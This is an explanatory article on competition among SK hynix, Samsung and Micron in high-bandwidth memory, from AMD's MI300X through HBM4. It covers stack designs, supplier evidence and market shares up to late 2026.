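TechInsights' finding does not rule out a second supplier, because a teardown identifies the memory only in the unit opened, and AMD could have used another maker's stacks in other batches. A buyer of AMD's size has good reason to use more than one supplier, since any one of them may run short or have a production problem. By September 2024, AMD expected $4.5 billion in data centre GPU sales that year, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, listed Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among the adopters of the MI300, according to a conference transcript from AMD (2024).

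For example, a single analysis would not have identified both memory suppliers for AMD's later MI350 series. KED Global reported in June 2025 that AMD had named Samsung and Micron as the suppliers, but TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes only Samsung's memory.

One teardown is still useful evidence about who the main supplier was. If SK hynix had supplied 90% of MI300Xs, TechInsights would have had only a 10% chance of picking a unit with Samsung's memory at random. If SK hynix had supplied 20%, the chance would have been 80%. The finding therefore makes it unlikely that SK hynix supplied nearly all of them, but it says little about a smaller share. (TechInsights may not have picked at random, of course, and a unit bought soon after the launch could differ from those AMD sold a year later.)

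Searches in English and Korean found no statement from AMD or SK hynix that the MI300X contained SK hynix's memory, and AMD's data sheet does not name a memory maker. SK hynix's silence is only weak evidence that the MI300X did not contain its memory, because customers often ask suppliers to keep orders confidential. No published teardown identifies the maker either. Yole Group's *SK Hynix HBM3* analyses memory taken from Nvidia's GH200.

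## How did Samsung and Micron compete with SK hynix's stack?

Samsung matched the stack within about two months with its own twelve-die, 24 GB HBM3. Micron reached 24 GB with eight dies that each held more data, and its stack was also faster. In April 2024, SK hynix said that customers wanted faster eight-die stacks that year. It returned to twelve dies in September 2024 to reach 36 GB.

### Why buyers wanted a second supplier

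Liu and Ju estimated that SK hynix had 50% of the market for all generations of HBM in 2022, Samsung 40% and Micron 10%. SK hynix was the only company mass producing HBM3 as of April 2023, and Liu and Ju expected this to lift its overall HBM share to 53% that year. They thought Samsung and Micron would start mass producing HBM3 around the end of 2023 or in early 2024.

Relying on one supplier was risky for buyers. In March 2024, TrendForce linked a shortage of memory for Nvidia's H100 to Nvidia's reliance on SK hynix for most of that memory. A buyer with only one possible supplier also has little leverage on price.

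The long production cycle made both problems worse. HBM takes more than two quarters to make, so a buyer that runs short in January cannot get newly started stacks before July, even from a supplier it has already approved. If the buyer must first test a new supplier's memory for three months, and that supplier waits for approval before starting production, the stacks arrive in October at the earliest. A buyer therefore benefits from approving a second supplier well before a shortage. The HBM3 standard makes this easier, because a processor designed for one company's stacks can in principle work with another's.

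### Samsung's 24 GB HBM3

Samsung had delivered 24 GB samples by late June 2023. On its 27 July earnings call, it said it had begun shipping both 16 GB and 24 GB HBM3 to leading AI chip companies and cloud providers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM3 Shipment Begins... Doubling Capacity Next Year"*. "Shipping" can include samples, so volume production may not have started by then. Samsung was mass producing HBM3 by its next call, on 31 October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Semiconductor to Increase HBM Supply Next Year*, but Samsung did not say how much was the 24 GB version. The teardown of AMD's MI300X shows that the 24 GB version reached a product on sale.

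Samsung's stack had nearly the same specifications as SK hynix's. According to TechInsights, it was up to 10% more power-efficient than the previous generation and had stronger error correction, which repairs bits that the memory has stored or read wrongly. Samsung's HBM3 can correct 16-bit errors within a die, up from only single-bit errors in its HBM2E. The two companies' stacks differed mainly in assembly, where Samsung kept the film-based TC-NCF process and introduced an improved film.

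In July 2023, Samsung said customers had asked for more than about 1.5 billion gigabits of HBM that year, twice the 2022 volume. That would be enough for nearly a million MI300Xs, although much of it must have been older memory, since Ju named HBM2E as the market's main product in 2023. Samsung planned to at least double its HBM capacity in 2024. By October, it had raised the target to 2.5 times and agreed on volumes with its main customers.

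Samsung described this expansion as a way to keep the industry's top position, though TrendForce ranked SK hynix first. Samsung may have meant production capacity rather than market share.

HBM3's share of Samsung's HBM business then grew quickly. Samsung had predicted that HBM3 would make up more than half of its HBM volume in the first half of 2024, and it came to two-thirds of HBM sales, according to The Korea Times (2024). TrendForce wrote that small amounts of Samsung's HBM3 entered Nvidia's supply chain in late 2023, and it expected AMD's MI300 series to bring Samsung more growth.

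### Micron's faster stack with eight dies

Micron was behind both Korean companies and skipped ordinary HBM3, as Shilov (2023) explained in *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*. On 26 July 2023, Micron (2023) announced that customers were testing a faster product called HBM3 Gen2, which the industry later called HBM3E.

Each of Micron's dies holds 24 gigabits (3 GB), 50% more than the dies in the SK hynix and Samsung stacks. Eight of them therefore hold as much as twelve of the older kind:

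12 dies × 16 gigabits = 192 gigabits = 24 GB

8 dies × 24 gigabits = 192 gigabits = 24 GB

| | SK hynix 12-high HBM3 | Micron 8-high HBM3 Gen2 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM dies | 12 | 8 |
| Capacity of each die | 16 gigabits | 24 gigabits |
| Capacity of the stack | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Speed of each connection | 6.4 gigabits/s | over 9.2 gigabits/s |
| Bandwidth | 819 GB/s | about 1,200 GB/s |
| Time to read the full stack | 29 ms | 20 ms |
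| Samples announced | April 2023 | July 2023 |

The extra speed was valuable to AI companies. A processor with six of Micron's stacks could read the 140 GB language model from the earlier example about 50 times per second, compared with about 35 times with six of SK hynix's.

Fewer layers also made assembly easier, because the stack had fewer joints that could fail and its dies could be thicker within the same height. Micron did not publish its die thickness, but it said the stack fitted the industry's standard package size.

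Micron's die was difficult to make because fitting 24 gigabits on it required the company's newest manufacturing process, 1-beta. SK hynix could keep the 16-gigabit density it was already producing and focus on thinning and stacking the dies, which got a 24 GB stack to customers three months before Micron.

In its release, Micron called the product the industry's "highest-capacity HBM" and claimed 50% more capacity at a given stack height than "existing competitive solutions". That was true compared with the 16 GB stacks in mass production, but SK hynix and Samsung had already sent customers 24 GB stacks, which had the same capacity as Micron's. Micron's claim to the first *eight-high* 24 GB stack is more accurate.

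Micron also claimed 2.5 times the performance per watt of previous generations. It credited this partly to having twice as many TSVs as competing HBM3 and five times as much metal in a given area, which helps carry heat away. These are Micron's own figures, and it did not specify in the release which product it used for comparison.

### How long did the twelve-die design have an advantage?

Twelve-die stacks were the only 24 GB stacks available in volume for less than eight months. SK hynix had promised to supply its stack from the second half of 2023, so this period began in July at the earliest. It ended on 26 February 2024, when Micron (2024) announced volume production of its eight-high 24 GB stack for Nvidia's H200 accelerator, several months sooner than Ju had forecast. SK hynix delivered its own eight-high 24 GB HBM3E to customers in March.

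AMD launched the MI300X within that period, in December 2023. A company planning an accelerator for late 2024 could get the same capacity and more bandwidth from eight-high HBM3E stacks, so it had little reason to choose twelve-high HBM3 unless it was easier to obtain or cheaper. SK hynix did charge more for HBM3E, which may have mattered to some buyers.

SK hynix said on its April 2024 earnings call that the HBM3E customers wanted that year had eight layers, according to The Asia Business Daily. The company planned to finish developing a twelve-layer version in the third quarter and, after customers had certified it, to supply it in 2025, when it expected demand to rise significantly.

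Customers could now get 24 GB without twelve-die stacks, so those stacks were worth the extra difficulty only if they offered more than 24 GB.

### The return to twelve dies

A twelve-high stack of 24-gigabit dies holds 36 GB, and all three companies pursued this capacity in 2024. Micron planned to ship samples in March, and AnandTech's *Samsung Launches 12-Hi 36GB HBM3E Memory Stacks with 10 GT/s Speed* described a 1.28 TB/s Samsung version. In July, Samsung said it had been the first to sample a twelve-high HBM3E stack and was ready to increase production, according to The Asia Business Daily's *HBM Customer Agreement Volume Secured 4 Times YoY*.

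SK hynix was the first to announce mass production, on 25 September 2024. SK hynix (2024) said it would deliver the stacks to customers within the year, earlier than it had indicated in April. As in 2023, it used thinner dies and Advanced MR-MUF to keep the stack the same thickness as the eight-high version.

The speed was 9.6 gigabits per second for each connection, 50% more than HBM3's, and the capacity was also 50% higher than that of the 2023 stack. Four of the new stacks could therefore replace six of the old ones exactly:

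| | Six 12-high HBM3 stacks | Four 12-high HBM3E stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |

SK hynix said that one processor with four stacks could read the 70 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3 70B model 35 times per second. The calculation above gives the same rate for six of the 2023 stacks.

Samsung had samples but was slow to win Nvidia's business. Nvidia was still testing Samsung's eight-high HBM3E in July 2024. Nearly a year later, Samsung had not begun shipping HBM3E to Nvidia, according to KED Global's *Samsung supplies HBM3E to AMD's new accelerators* (2025).

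AMD was more receptive, and in June 2025 it named Samsung and Micron as the memory suppliers for its MI350 series, which has 288 GB of HBM3E in eight 36 GB stacks. KED Global called this the first official confirmation that anyone was buying Samsung's HBM3E. AMD did not name SK hynix, which had publicised AMD's testing in 2023.

### The contest in HBM4

HBM4 doubles the number of data connections to 2,048 per stack. The first versions still have twelve dies of 24 gigabits, so they hold 36 GB, the same as the largest HBM3E. AMD increased the total memory in its MI455X by raising the number of stacks to twelve, which together hold 432 GB and deliver 23.3 TB per second, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

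In March 2026, AMD and Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding covering HBM4 for the MI455X. In *AMD Taps Samsung As Primary HBM4 Partner For Instinct MI455X AI GPUs*, HotHardware expected Samsung to be the main supplier, but Nam (2026) called it only "a preferred supplier" in *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*. A memorandum is usually less binding than a purchase contract, and neither description rules out other suppliers.

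AMD's design may also make it easier to use several memory makers, because it runs each connection at about 7.6 gigabits per second, while Samsung rates its HBM4 at up to 13. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has only eight stacks and runs each connection at about 10.7 gigabits per second, which is harder for a memory maker to achieve.

For HBM4, Samsung used a newer DRAM manufacturing process than its competitors, who kept the one from HBM3E, and made the base die in its own 4-nanometre factory, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The newer process was a risk because new processes usually have lower yields at first, but it gave Samsung a fast product, and commercial shipments began in February 2026.

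SK hynix announced HBM4 samples in 2025 but still faced delays. According to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), TrendForce said in June 2026 that problems with the memory's data signals had held up customer approval and pushed full mass production into the third quarter. Samsung sent out samples of the next version, HBM4E, in May, a month before SK hynix. It plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027.

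### Market shares by late 2026

SK hynix's lead grew after 2022 and then shrank quickly. The 2022 figures below are from Liu and Ju, and the later ones are revenue shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The two sources may count differently, so small differences between 2022 and later years mean little.

| | 2022 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
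| SK hynix | 50% | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 40% | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 10% | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026. The investment bank Bernstein put Samsung's sales at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. These are rough estimates because Bernstein derived them from South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company produces HBM.

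Samsung itself was more cautious. On its October earnings call, it said its share of the HBM market appeared to have reached its share of the whole DRAM market, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. TrendForce put that DRAM share at 37.8% for the quarter, according to 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. If Samsung had 37.8% of HBM and Micron still had 18%, SK hynix would have about 44% and remain the leader. Bernstein's figures give Micron the same share but put Samsung at about 44% and SK hynix at about 38%.

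SK hynix told investors in July that competitors could not quickly copy its mass-production experience or its customers' trust, Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. But SK hynix still depends heavily on Nvidia. Nam cites an estimate by the financial firm Macquarie that Nvidia buys about 65% of SK hynix's HBM, while the brokerage KB Securities expects Nvidia to buy 35% of Samsung's in 2027. Nvidia has spread its HBM orders more widely since the H100. JPMorgan projected that SK hynix would supply 54% of Nvidia's HBM in 2026, leaving nearly half for Samsung and Micron.
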